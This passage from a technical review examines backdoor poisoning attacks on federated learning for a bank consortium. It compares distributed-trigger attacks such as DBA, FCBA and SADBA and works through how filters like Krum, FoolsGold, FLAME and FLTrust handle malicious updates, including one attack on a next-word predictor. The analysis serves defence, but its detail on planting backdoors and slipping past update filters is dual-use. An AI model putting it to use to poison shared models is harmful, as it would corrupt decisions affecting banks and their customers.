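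In the main tests, the attacker controlled 10% of participants and began the attack after the shared model's initial training. The repeated attack lasted 300 rounds, with participants chosen at random, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. In the single-round attack, all the malicious participants took part and scaled their updates. The table shows average success rates for a fixed trigger at the end of the attack period.

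| Attack | Data | Plain averaging | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, unscaled | Photographs | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Repeated, unscaled | Handwriting | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Single round, scaled | Photographs | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Single round, scaled | Handwriting | 87.6% | 0.5% |

Clipping almost completely stopped the scaled attack, as Sun and colleagues had found in their own tests. It did little against repeated unscaled updates, which are not unusually large. With plain averaging, the unscaled backdoor in the photograph model stayed above 50% success for 263 rounds after the attack ended. Clipping reduced this to 127 rounds. In the handwriting model, the backdoor lasted about 50 rounds with or without clipping.

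An attack called IBA, which uses a separate model to calculate its trigger, reached a 100% success rate on photographs. Triggers calculated this way succeeded up to 60% of the time even before any poisoning, so the 100% figure overstates the backdoor's effect.

Scaled updates also worked on text models. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack ended, in both a next-word predictor and a tweet sentiment classifier. The sentiment classifier's clean accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began, then gradually recovered. A coordinator might notice such a drop if it tests the model after every round, but would probably miss it if it tests only the finished model.

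BackFed doesn't cover loan or transaction records, and Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their way of dividing the data may not capture how much data can differ between organisations.

### A consortium of five to twenty banks

Most simulated federations resemble large groups of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe such systems as having thousands to billions of participants, with the coordinator picking a small fraction in each round. Federations of organisations have between 2 and 100 members, and all take part in every round.

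Shejwalkar and colleagues criticise research on untargeted poisoning for assuming that attackers control 20% to 50% of participants. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach even 25%. They consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for attackers who manipulate updates, and 0.1% for those who can only poison data. At these levels, many rounds include no attacker, which is a large part of the reason plain averaging withstood the attacks in their tests.

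A small consortium doesn't have that protection. One dishonest member is 20% of a group of five and 5% of a group of twenty. Sun and colleagues' attack worked with one attacker among 30 participants in each round, so a single dishonest bank would have more influence in a consortium of five to twenty. The factor by which it must multiply its update to replace the shared model is also smaller in a smaller group. With η = 1, the factor is 5 for five banks and 20 for twenty.

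Shejwalkar and colleagues point to the contracts between banks and also argue that an intruder would have to stay inside a bank's systems for a long time, whereas most data breaches are brief and only steal information. This argument is weaker against an attack that uses a single scaled update, because the attacker needs control for just one round. But clipping can stop that attack, and an attack repeated across rounds does require lasting access, which is easier for an employee to maintain than for an intruder.

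BackFed's repeated attack on photographs resembles the ten-bank case in that, on average, one of the ten participants in each round was malicious. But participants were selected at random, so about a third of the rounds would have had no attacker. Ten banks would all take part in every round, so the dishonest one could renew the backdoor until training stopped, and the nine honest banks' corrections would be just as regular. These results don't show which effect would be stronger.

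Tests on loan data come somewhat closer to a real consortium. Zhou and colleagues used scaled updates to attack a federation of 51 simulated banks, more than twice as many as in the groups considered here. None of these studies tested five to twenty banks on loan or fraud data with every bank taking part in every round.

A consortium could also have more than one dishonest member. Lian and colleagues name colluding organisations as a realistic threat. Adding attackers who used the same full trigger raised the attack's success rate in all of their comparisons, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. In a group of ten, a second dishonest bank would double the attackers' share of members to 20%.

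## Splitting a trigger among several participants

Colluding banks can divide a trigger among themselves, so that each bank poisons its training records with one piece and the complete trigger appears only at decision time. Xie and colleagues introduced this distributed backdoor attack (DBA) in 2020 and concluded that it was more effective, longer-lasting and stealthier than an attack with an undivided trigger.

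Many later attacks build on DBA, and researchers often use it to test defences. However, the original experiments compared several attackers, who each had one piece of the trigger, with a single attacker who had all of it. If the group does better, the reason could be either that the trigger was split or that there were more attackers. A consortium of banks would need to know which in order to decide whether to worry more about how attackers arrange a trigger or about how many members could be dishonest.

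### How the attack works

Suppose three of the ten banks are dishonest, and their trigger sets six columns of a loan record to chosen values. Each bank takes two of the columns. Bank i writes its two values into some of its records, gives those records the target label, and trains on them together with ordinary records. Xie and colleagues write its aim as:

max over w_i of Σ_{j in S_poi} P[G(t+1)(R(x_j, φ_i)) = τ] + Σ_{j in S_cln} P[G(t+1)(x_j) = y_j]

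Here w_i stands for the parameters of bank i's local model, and S_poi and S_cln are its poisoned and ordinary records. The function R inserts the piece φ_i into record x_j, τ is the target label, and P is the probability that the next shared model, G(t+1), gives the stated label. In an undivided attack, φ_i is the complete trigger for every attacker, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. A bank can't calculate G(t+1) before the other banks have sent their updates, so in practice it trains its local model with an ordinary loss function.

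The attackers have to agree on the pieces of the trigger in advance but can then train independently. If they scale up their updates, they take turns, because several scaled updates in one round changed the shared model so much that its accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed.

A simplified example gives one possible reason why the complete trigger works even though no attacker trains on it. Suppose each piece of the trigger adds evidence for the target label, and the model chooses that label once the evidence reaches 6. If three attackers all train on the complete trigger, they can stop when its three pieces add 2 each. If each attacker trains on only one piece, they have to continue until that piece adds 6 by itself, so the complete trigger adds 18. If honest training later halves every contribution, the shared trigger falls to 3 and fails, while the divided one falls to 9 and still works.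 Real neural networks don't simply add evidence this way, and some of the results below fit the explanation better than others.

### The LOAN experiment

Xie and colleagues tested DBA on LOAN and three image datasets. They divided LOAN by state among 51 participants, kept 91 features (Zhou and colleagues count 90, plus the label) and used 80% of the records for training. They report that the dataset has 1,808,534 records, but their counts for the nine loan statuses add up to 2,260,668. The smaller number is 80% of the larger, to the nearest record, so it is probably the size of the training set.

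The model was a neural network with three fully connected layers. Ten participants took part in each round, including three attackers who each altered two features.

To choose the trigger, the researchers trained a decision tree to imitate a clean model and ranked the features by their importance in that tree. They picked six features that scored between 1 and 8 out of 100. These count a borrower's overdue accounts, bankruptcies, tax liens and other adverse public records. The attackers set each feature slightly above its highest value in the data, so a record with the complete trigger describes someone with, for example, 20 bankruptcies and 100 tax liens. After the attack, the same six features scored between 28 and 82 in a tree trained to imitate the poisoned model.

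The target label was "does not meet the credit policy, fully paid", which applies to 1,988 loans, or about 0.09% of the total. An untampered model would rarely predict this class for ordinary records, so a high success rate is unlikely to be an accident. However, values this extreme could have odd effects on any model. The label makes little sense as a credit outcome for an attacker to target, because it describes a loan that the borrower repaid.

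The paper shows the success rates for LOAN only as curves. When the attackers took part in every round, the complete trigger succeeded more often than any of its three pieces and became effective sooner. The pieces also grew more effective as the poisoning continued. The three attackers, with one piece each, succeeded more often than one attacker with the complete trigger. When the attackers instead sent one scaled update each, both the divided and single-attacker versions reached a high success rate and then declined, but the divided version declined more slowly. The paper gives figures for handwritten digits, where the divided version still succeeded 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the single attacker.

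In one LOAN test, a trigger made of the six unimportant features still succeeded 85.72% of the time twenty rounds after a scaled attack, while one made of six important features had fallen to 0%. Honest training keeps adjusting the parameters that handle important features, which may be why that backdoor disappeared. But five of the six important features were repayment data, such as the outstanding principal and the size of the last payment. In a model for new applications, which couldn't use that data, bankruptcies and overdue accounts might become important, and a backdoor that relies on them might fade faster.

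### An unequal comparison

Xie and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by matching the number of altered values. If each attacker poisons 10 records per batch, three attackers who alter two features per record make 60 changes in total, the same as one attacker who alters six. But the three attackers together train on 30 poisoned records instead of 10 and send three malicious updates instead of one.

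In an appendix, Xie and colleagues let the single attacker send three scaled updates as well. The single attacker poisoned 3 records per batch and each of the three DBA attackers poisoned 9, so both attacks again altered the same number of values. The divided trigger still did better on LOAN and on handwritten digits, but the complete trigger did better on both sets of photographs. Xie and colleagues thought this test was not entirely fair to DBA, because one participant could attack three times. It is still the best evidence on whether splitting itself helps on loan data, but the result is ambiguous because the divided attack used three times as many poisoned records.

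### FCBA, SSRDBA and SADBA

Three later attacks each address a different weakness of DBA. All three were tested on images only.

*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FCBA, an attack designed to make the backdoor's success rate fall more slowly after the last malicious update. FCBA gives each attacker a different combination of trigger pieces, ranging from a single piece to all but one. A trigger with m pieces has 2^m − 2 such combinations, so four pieces require 14 attackers. The table shows success rates after 120 rounds of honest training.

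| Images | DBA, 4 attackers | FCBA, 14 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64.6% | 99.5% |
| Photographs | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| Traffic signs | 1.0% | 57.8% |

Because FCBA had ten more attackers than DBA, Liu and colleagues also ran DBA with 14 malicious updates, sent by either 4 or 14 attackers. They concluded that the combinations and the extra rounds of poisoning both made the backdoor last longer, but that the effect of the extra attackers was uncertain. They didn't test 14 attackers with the complete trigger.

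In DBA, if the coordinator never selects one attacker, or that attacker refuses to cooperate, its piece of the trigger never reaches the shared model. SSRDBA, published in 2025, addresses this by arranging the pieces in a circle and giving each attacker several neighbouring ones, so that their shares overlap. According to Lian and colleagues, if the trigger has n pieces and each attacker holds m of them, any n − m + 1 attackers cover the whole trigger. With four pieces and two per attacker, any three of the four attackers are enough. In a consortium where every bank takes part in every round, selection isn't a problem, so the overlap would matter mainly if an attacker dropped out.

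FCBA would need 510 attackers for a trigger split into nine pieces, more than the number of participants in most of the federations in these tests. *SADBA*, by Feng, Lai and colleagues, instead spreads the combinations of pieces evenly over however many attackers are available. It also chooses the best position for the trigger in each image and adjusts the attackers' training so that none falls behind. On clothing images, with four pieces, SADBA's success rate was 49% after 50 rounds, compared with 31% for FCBA.

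The attacks that Feng and colleagues compared also did damage that any coordinator testing the model would have noticed. In their large federation, clean accuracy on photographs was still below 45% for every method 50 rounds after the attack. The method for choosing the trigger's position has no direct equivalent in a table, where an attacker can't move a value for "bankruptcies" into another column.

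FCBA is impractical for banks because fourteen attackers would be most of a consortium of twenty, and a group that large could control the average without an elaborate trigger.

### Separating extra attackers from splitting

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a divided trigger with the same attackers using the complete one. They then ran that comparison themselves, in 875 training runs with a design of three main arms:

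- **A:** one attacker trains on the complete trigger.
- **B:** four attackers all train on the complete trigger.
- **C:** the same four attackers train on one piece each.

B − A measures the effect of extra attackers, and C − B measures the effect of splitting. In arms B and C, the attackers send the same number of malicious updates, based on the same poisoned images and with the same weight in the average. All three arms use the same participants, data and order of selection, so each run in one arm has an exact counterpart in the others.

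In the main experiment, 100 participants held unequal mixes of images, and the coordinator averaged ten updates per round. The attackers didn't scale their updates. In one version, the coordinator picked participants at random during a 200-round attack. In the other, all four attackers took part in every round of a 20-round attack. The attackers then left, and the honest participants trained for another 100 rounds. Each figure is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

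Extra attackers raised the success rate in every repetition of every setting. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The 83.4-point gain came from a supplementary test with 14 attackers instead of four. With four, the largest average gain was 64.6 points.

Splitting had a smaller effect, changing the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points in settings where Lian and colleagues tuned B and C equally. That range excludes larger losses in small convolutional networks, which reached 56 points with DBA's trigger layout. In those cases, the researchers had chosen an amount of local training that suited B but was too little for the pieces. When each arm used its best setting, C did slightly better than B.

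The table shows success rates after the 100 honest rounds, again with DBA's layout.

| Images and model | Attackers selected | A: one attacker | B: four, complete trigger | C: four, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | At random | 81.6% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Digits, fully connected | Every round | 80.3% | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| Clothing, fully connected | At random | 62.3% | 96.1% | 98.2% |
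| Clothing, fully connected | Every round | 53.0% | 85.1% | 97.6% |
| Photographs, convolutional | At random | 17.2% | 53.2% | 43.6% |
| Photographs, convolutional | Every round | 15.8% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

The fully connected networks are the closest match to the LOAN model. Splitting the trigger helped in every test of these networks, by 0.2 to 12.5 points, but adding attackers helped more. These results fit the explanation that the trigger pieces add up, but the photograph results don't, because the divided backdoor faded faster than the shared one in those tests.

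Lian and colleagues also reproduced DBA's scaled attack on photographs. After 100 honest rounds, the attack's success rate was 8.5 points higher with four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger than with one attacker who sent a single update, much as Xie and colleagues had reported. But with four attackers who each used the complete trigger, it was 22.8 points higher. One attacker who sent four updates did nearly as well as those four, so the advantage seems to come from the number of malicious updates rather than the number of attackers.

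With 14 attackers in both groups, FCBA's combinations beat the complete trigger by 9.1 points on photographs and 1.9 on clothing after 100 honest rounds. Having 14 attackers instead of one added 58.2 and 83.4 points in the same tests. On photographs, the backdoor lasted longer with overlapping pieces, as in SSRDBA, than with DBA's separate pieces. The overlapping pieces kept 10 to 14 points more success, roughly matching the complete trigger.

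Each setting was repeated only five times, so even when all five repetitions show an effect in the same direction, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The effect of extra attackers is still convincing because it appeared in 30 separate comparisons. The evidence on splitting is weaker, particularly because the researchers designed 365 of the 875 runs after seeing the main results and call those runs exploratory.

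### Single pieces as triggers

Dividing the trigger changed what the model learned much more than it changed the success rate. In arm C, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the complete trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in arm B. One piece alone succeeded at least 80% of the time in 19 of 60 models in arm C and in none in arm B.

Lian and colleagues also looked for models in which the complete trigger worked but no smaller combination of its pieces did, and found none in any arm. A divided attack therefore plants several triggers that each work to some extent, and the complete pattern is the most effective. In the fully connected networks, the most effective single piece reached a median of 86% of the complete trigger's success on digits and 69% on clothing.

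Xie and colleagues presented the weakness of single trigger pieces as part of what makes DBA stealthy. They showed handwritten digits that the model classified correctly with any one piece but misclassified with all four. The medians suggest that these examples are not typical.

The finding also matters for testing defences. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that use DBA to evaluate a defence or to compare with a new attack, and none measured the success of individual pieces. A defence could disable the complete trigger and leave a piece working, although this didn't happen in the repairs that Lian and colleagues tried.

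### The position of the pieces

DBA's standard image trigger consists of four short bars, a few pixels apart, in the top-left corner. Lian and colleagues found that splitting the trigger helped when the bars were farther apart. In one photograph model, after 100 honest rounds, the divided trigger (arm C) was 9.6 points less successful than the complete trigger (arm B) with the bars close together. It was 3.8 points more successful with the bars eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points more successful with one bar in each corner of the image. Moving the bars from their close position to the corners raised the complete trigger's success by only 2.3 points and the divided trigger's by 28.5.

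Corner pieces also gave the divided trigger an advantage in a second photograph model, on greyscale photographs and on traffic signs, though the gain on traffic signs was only 2.6 points. In the small convolutional networks, splitting the trigger into corner pieces caused early losses of about 63 points, but the researchers didn't repeat those runs with more local training.

Xie and colleagues had found the opposite, with DBA having a low success rate when the pieces were in the four corners. They suggested that convolutional networks, which examine small neighbouring areas of an image, couldn't connect pieces so far apart. However, Xie and colleagues sent one scaled update per attacker, while Lian and colleagues used repeated, unscaled updates in their corner tests. Neither paper establishes which difference explains the conflicting results. Lian and colleagues also can't tell whether the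 benefit comes from the distance between the pieces or from their position at the edge of the image.

### Results against update filters

The claim that DBA is stealthy is based largely on tests against two methods of filtering updates, RFA and FoolsGold. RFA replaces the average of the updates with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another over time.

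On LOAN, neither RFA nor FoolsGold stopped the attack, whether it came from a single attacker or three DBA attackers. Under RFA, the single attacker needed over 20 more rounds than the DBA attackers. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the DBA updates being closer to the median, at an average distance of 0.71 to 0.75 compared with 0.81 for the single attacker. That difference is slight compared with the variation of about 0.5 from round to round. FoolsGold gave the three DBA attackers weights of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.57, all lower than the single attacker's 0.98. Their combined weight of 1.18 was higher only because there were three attackers.

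Multi-Krum, a stricter filter that keeps only the updates closest to the others, did better. On LOAN, both versions of the attack performed poorly against it and failed against Bulyan, a related method. On photographs, Multi-Krum stopped the single attacker completely, but DBA, with four attackers, could still succeed.

Lian and colleagues tested Multi-Krum and two other filters, FLAME and FLTrust, against the same four attackers using either the complete trigger or pieces of it. FLAME groups similar updates and removes outliers, while FLTrust compares each update with one that the coordinator computes from its own clean data. All three filters kept every version below 3% success on digits and clothing. On photographs, the complete trigger succeeded 9.4% to 27.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% to 8.8% for the pieces. The filters also accepted a smaller share of the malicious updates when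 the attackers used pieces. For example, FLTrust accepted 58.2% of them, compared with 63.5% for the complete trigger.

On the simpler images, some filters accepted slightly more updates when the attackers split the trigger, but the attack still failed. On photographs, clipping with a small amount of noise did not stop either version. The complete trigger succeeded 71.5% of the time and the split trigger 60.7%.

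Splitting the trigger therefore didn't help attackers get past any of these filters when the number of attackers was equal. These tests didn't include RFA or FoolsGold, the basis for the original claim. They also used only convolutional networks and the compact layout, so it is unknown whether corner pieces, or pieces in a fully connected network, would do better.

### Loan columns instead of image patches

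Lian and colleagues tested only patches in images. Their summary of the 19 studies lists LOAN as a dataset for only two of them, DBA and CoBA. In CoBA, all the attackers share one trigger.

Extra attackers should have the same effect on loan records, because the effect follows from the averaging rule and doesn't depend on the data. With ten banks and η = 1, three attackers who send the same poisoned model move the shared model 30% of the way towards it in one round, compared with 10% for one attacker. The gain in success rate may be smaller on LOAN than on photographs, though. Xie and colleagues found LOAN easier to attack, and two more attackers can't add much if one already succeeds most of the time.

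Single pieces probably also work on loan records, at least with a trigger like the one in the LOAN experiment. They had a strong effect on the fully connected image models, and they became more effective on LOAN as the attack continued. Each piece in the LOAN experiment consisted of values that no real borrower had, so an attacker could train a model to respond to one piece without affecting ordinary decisions, but a range check would reject those values.

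A trigger made of ordinary values is different because it is hard to find when the combination is rare, and splitting it could remove that rarity. In the earlier example of afternoon rent payments, about 200 transfers in a million match all three values by accident. If three banks each trained on one value (the amount, the hour or the reference), and each value worked alone, about 179,000 transfers in a million would match at least one (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.179). The model would miss about 18% of ordinary frauds, assuming fraud is unrelated to the three values. The consortium would probably notice, and the honest banks would have many correctly labelled frauds that contradict the rule. None of these studies tested such a trigger, and the separate values might work less reliably in practice than this calculation assumes.

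A traditional scorecard can't learn the combined rule, but it could in principle learn to add points for each piece of the trigger separately. However, many scorecards group values into ranges. If one range covers "three or more bankruptcies", a borrower with 20 gets the same points as a borrower with three, so the attacker can't give the trigger its own score.

The results on position have no direct equivalent in a loan table, because the order of its columns is arbitrary. A fully connected network can learn the same rule from any column order fixed before training. How closely two columns are related might play a similar role to distance. Bankruptcies and tax liens, for instance, are both kinds of adverse public record, so the count of each tends to rise with the total number of such records. A new experiment could compare trigger pieces in related columns with pieces in unrelated ones.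 The columns would need to be similarly important, because importance alone made the difference between 85.72% and 0% on LOAN.

The filters also need another test on loan data. Multi-Krum worked against both versions of the attack on LOAN, but DBA could get past it on photographs. Banks in different regions or markets may also send very different honest updates, which would make a malicious one harder to pick out. Xie and colleagues found that DBA got past RFA and FoolsGold more easily on photographs when the participants' data differed more.

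Most of the software for such an experiment already exists. The code that Xie, Huang and colleagues published with DBA prepares the loan data and includes parameters for LOAN. Researchers could give the same three attackers first the complete trigger and then one piece each, keeping the numbers of poisoned records and updates equal, and measure how often the attack succeeds with every combination of pieces. For the result to apply to credit decisions, they would have to remove the repayment columns and use trigger values that a real applicant could have.

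## Filtering and limiting the updates that banks send

Before combining the updates, the coordinator can discard suspicious ones, shrink them or give them less weight. Researchers call these methods robust aggregation. Each method relies on a measurable property of the updates, such as their size, direction or distance from one another.

Suppose a smaller consortium of five banks trains a fraud model that has only two parameters. The first is the weight on a payee the customer has never paid before. The second makes the model more lenient towards the attacker's trigger, early-afternoon rent payments. Banks A to D are honest and bank E is malicious. They send these updates, in hundredths:

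| Bank | New payee | Trigger | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3.16 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4.12 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 5.39 |
| E | 4 | 10 | 10.77 |

The size of an update, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The honest banks' average update is (4, 1). Including bank E makes the average (4, 2.8), which nearly triples the change to the trigger parameter. A real model has far more parameters, but the filters do the same arithmetic.

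### Distance between updates

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted average can withstand even one malicious participant who knows the other updates. They proposed a rule called Krum, which gives each of the n updates a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates V_j nearest to V_i

Here f is the largest number of malicious participants that the coordinator expects. Krum uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. With five banks and f = 1, each update's score depends on the two updates nearest to it. Bank C scores 2, A and B score 3, D scores 7 and E scores 146, so Krum selects C's update, (4, 1).

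Krum's proof requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, where n is the number of banks and f is the number of malicious ones. Five banks can therefore tolerate one malicious member and ten can tolerate three, but four can't tolerate any.

Krum uses only one update, so it discards what the other banks have learned. In *FedBAP*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested defenses on photographs. Krum kept the average attack success rate at 1.3%, but its clean accuracy was 44.0%, compared with 85.8% under plain averaging. Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, had a clean accuracy of 78.8%, but the attack succeeded 56.1% of the time.

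Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, used the geometric median instead, the point v with the smallest total weighted distance to the updates:

minimise over v: Σ α_i ‖v − u_i‖

The weights α_i can be equal or reflect how much data each bank has. Because the distances aren't squared, an extreme update affects the result no more than a moderate one in the same direction. In the example, the geometric median is (4, 1), and it would stay there if bank E reported 1,000 for the trigger instead of 10.

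A computer has to approach this point in steps. *FedSECA* (2024) gives a common procedure, which repeatedly averages the updates, weighting each by α_i divided by its distance from the current estimate. In this example, the trigger value starts at the plain average of 2.80 and falls to 1.72, 1.41 and then 1.25. *FedSECA* stops after three steps, so some of bank E's influence would remain.

The geometric median can withstand malicious banks if they hold less than half the total weight. If banks are weighted by how much data they have, one very large bank could hold more than half by itself. With one malicious bank in five and equal weights, the result can be at most 2.67 times as far from any chosen reference point as the farthest honest update. The malicious bank therefore can't move the result arbitrarily far, but it can still shift it slightly towards a backdoor.

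Two simpler rules, the median and the trimmed mean, treat each parameter separately. For the trigger parameter, the five values in order are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 10. The median is 1, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 1.33. Dao and colleagues found that neither rule effectively stopped attacks repeated over many rounds, and that no robust aggregation method they tested was reliable against triggers that the attacker had optimised by computer.

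### Size and direction

Clipping shrinks any update larger than a limit S:

u′ = u · min(1, S/‖u‖)

With S = 6, the honest updates stay the same and bank E's becomes (2.23, 5.57), so the average is (3.65, 1.91). Bank E still nearly doubles the change to the trigger parameter, before any random noise the coordinator may add. Because clipping never rejects an update, bank E can do this in every round.

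Three other methods compare directions, using cosine similarity. This is 1 for two updates that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

FoolsGold penalises resemblance because it assumes that attackers share a goal while honest participants' updates differ. The coordinator adds up each participant's past updates to get a history H_i, and compares the histories. A simplified version of its rule is:

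weight_i = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between H_i and any other history)

If the five banks sent the same updates every round, bank A's weight would be 0.030, those of B, C and D would be 0.003 or less, and E's would be 0.310. Bank E would have about 90% of the total weight, and the change to the trigger parameter would be 8.98. The full method makes further adjustments, but they don't solve the basic problem that a lone attacker has no fellow attacker whose updates resemble its own.

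FLAME uses the same similarities but keeps the main group of similar updates and treats outliers as suspect. In the example, every pair of honest updates has a similarity of at least 0.93, while bank E's update has a similarity of at most 0.69 to any of them, so FLAME would remove it. FLAME then clips the remaining updates to the median size, 4.12, which affects only bank D's. Finally, it averages them and adds noise.

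In FLTrust, the coordinator trains on its own small clean dataset to produce a reference update g_0, rescales every bank's update to the same size as g_0, and weights each one by its agreement with g_0:

weight_i = max(0, cos(u_i, g_0))

If g_0 is (4, 1), the honest banks' weights are between 0.97 and 1, and bank E's is 0.59. FLTrust gives an update zero weight only if its angle to the reference is 90 degrees or more, and bank E's isn't close to that. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, object that giving the coordinator its own dataset contradicts the privacy aims of federated learning. A consortium's members would also need to agree on who supplies and labels those records.

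| Rule | New payee | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of honest banks only | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain averaging | 4.00 | 2.80 |
| Krum | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Geometric median, exact | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| Clipping at 6, before noise | 3.65 | 1.91 |
| FoolsGold, simplified | 4.00 | 8.98 |
| FLAME, before noise | 3.71 | 0.88 |
| FLTrust | 3.65 | 1.33 |

The example favours the distance rules because bank E's update is so conspicuous. In tests on clothing images with 30% malicious participants, *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) reports that a backdoor succeeded 100% of the time under the geometric median, 99.5% under a trimmed mean and 77.4% under the median of each parameter. FoolsGold lowered the success rate to 39.5%, probably because there were several similar attackers to detect.

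*When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tested defences on network intrusion detection, where, as in fraud screening, the model looks for hostile events among mostly ordinary activity. Krum, trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLTrust all failed to stop strong targeted backdoors.

### An honest bank with unusual customers

The calculations would give the same result if the update (4, 10) came from an honest bank with many student customers who really do pay their rent in the early afternoon. Krum would ignore the update and FLAME would remove it. If this happened in every round, the shared model would learn little from the bank's records, even though they contain information the other banks lack, and might keep flagging its customers' rent payments as fraud.

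Krum's proof excludes this case by assuming that honest updates are independent random draws from the same distribution. It also limits how much they can vary. For five banks with one malicious, the typical distance between an honest update and the true update must be less than 23.6% of the true update's size. In the example, the honest updates are typically 1 away from their average, which has a size of 4.12. That distance is 24.3% of the average's size, so even these four similar banks would exceed the limit if their average were the true update. *FedSurrogate* (2026) notes that Krum's guarantee fails when honest participants' data differ so much that their updates look like an attack. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only whether the model keeps learning its ordinary task, which a model can do while also learning a backdoor.

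FoolsGold can penalise honest participants for being too similar. *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with ten participants who each held photographs from every class, in different amounts. With no attackers, accuracy was 89.0% under plain averaging and 9.7% under FoolsGold, which is about the same as guessing among ten classes.

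A more lenient filter protects unusual participants but may also let more malicious updates through. Tabassum and Wu left out one of their outlier checks when participants' data differed, to avoid excluding honest updates. With 30% malicious participants, the attack's success rate on clothing images was 9.1% when the data differed moderately and 20.1% when the data differed more. The missing check may not be the only reason for the higher rate, because more varied data also makes malicious updates harder to identify.

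If a filter repeatedly rejects the same bank's updates, the consortium's coordinator can ask the bank about its customers and have someone check a sample of its records on site. This isn't possible in a federation of anonymous phones. These checks would take time, so they suit a review between training runs better than a decision in every round.

Filters also depend on most participants having clean data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) criticises earlier defences for considering only deliberately malicious participants. If all five banks bought merchant data from the same supplier and the supplier had tampered with it, the banks' updates could shift together, and no bank would stand out.

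### Secure aggregation hides what filters measure

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, which in the example is (20, 14). The coordinator could calculate the average, (4, 2.8), but it couldn't tell whether bank E had sent a 10 for the trigger or all five banks had sent 2.8. Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME and FLTrust need each bank's update, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

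Pillutla and colleagues found a way to compute the geometric median with secure aggregation. In each step, the coordinator sends out its current estimate, and each participant calculates its own weight from the distance between its update and that estimate. Secure aggregation then returns only the weighted average. This takes about three times as much communication as plain averaging.

The method assumes that participants calculate their weights honestly, even if they have poisoned their data or updates. It could help against a fraud analyst who edits case records but not against an engineer who controls all of the bank's training software. Pillutla and colleagues note that no method built only from secure averages can withstand participants who can also cheat during aggregation, and they suggest that secure hardware could address this weakness.

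Clipping is also possible when updates are hidden. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that each participant can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is within the size limit without revealing the update.

The geometric median and clipping are therefore the easiest of these defences to combine with secure aggregation, but both have performed poorly against repeated attacks that use updates of ordinary size. A consortium that wants stronger filtering may have to let the coordinator see individual updates, which can reveal information about each bank's customers. That may be acceptable if the coordinator is a regulated institution under contract, but it weakens one of the main reasons for using federated learning.

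### An early test on loan data

Fu and colleagues' study, first circulated in 2019, is one of the few to test filters on LOAN. Their method is called residual-based reweighting. For each parameter, it sorts the participants' values, fits a straight line that a few extreme values can't move much, and measures each value's distance from the line, called the residual.

For the trigger parameter in the five-bank example, the line is y = 0.83x − 1.25, where x is a value's rank from 1 to 5. Bank E's value of 10 is 7.08 above the line, while the honest values are all within 0.6 of it. With Fu and colleagues' recommended settings, the honest banks each get a confidence of 1 for this parameter and bank E gets 0.18. The method then combines each bank's confidence values across all parameters into one weight for that bank, emphasizing parameters where confidence differs more between banks. If a bank's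 confidence for a parameter is extremely low, the method also replaces the bank's value for that parameter with the corresponding value on the line.

The LOAN test used the same target label, type of network and division of data by state as the DBA experiment. The attackers again set six features to large values. The table shows the results after 100 rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Rule | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
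|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, unscaled | Plain averaging | 93.65% | 99.71% |
| Repeated, unscaled | Residual-based reweighting | 94.50% | 0.00% |
| One update, scaled by 100 | Plain averaging | 94.11% | 98.96% |
| One update, scaled by 100 | Residual-based reweighting | 95.06% | 0.00% |

The median, the trimmed mean and a related rule called the repeated median also reduced the attack's success rate to 0.00% in both cases. Under FoolsGold, the repeated attack succeeded 99.96% of the time. The loan test therefore shows that filtering can work on financial records, but it doesn't show that the new method is better than a simple median.

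The methods did perform differently on the photographs. With one attacker among ten participants, a repeated attack succeeded 73.1% of the time under the median, 84.6% under the trimmed mean and 9.7% under residual-based reweighting. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure of the median and trimmed mean to the size of the photograph model, which had about 1,000 times as many parameters as their model for handwritten digits. When they trained the larger model on the digits, both rules failed there too. The small loan model may therefore have been easier to protect.

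This result doesn't settle whether medians protect loan models. Xie and colleagues found that the geometric median failed on LOAN when three of the ten participants in each round were attackers. Fu and colleagues tested the median of each parameter instead, and don't state how many attackers they used on LOAN. Both studies used extreme trigger values, so neither tested whether a filter can stop a trigger made of ordinary values.

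### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Attackers who know how a defence works can often defeat it. Fenaux and colleagues defeated seven defences with one to four malicious participants out of 20. Researchers have responded by combining several measurements or changing how honest participants train.

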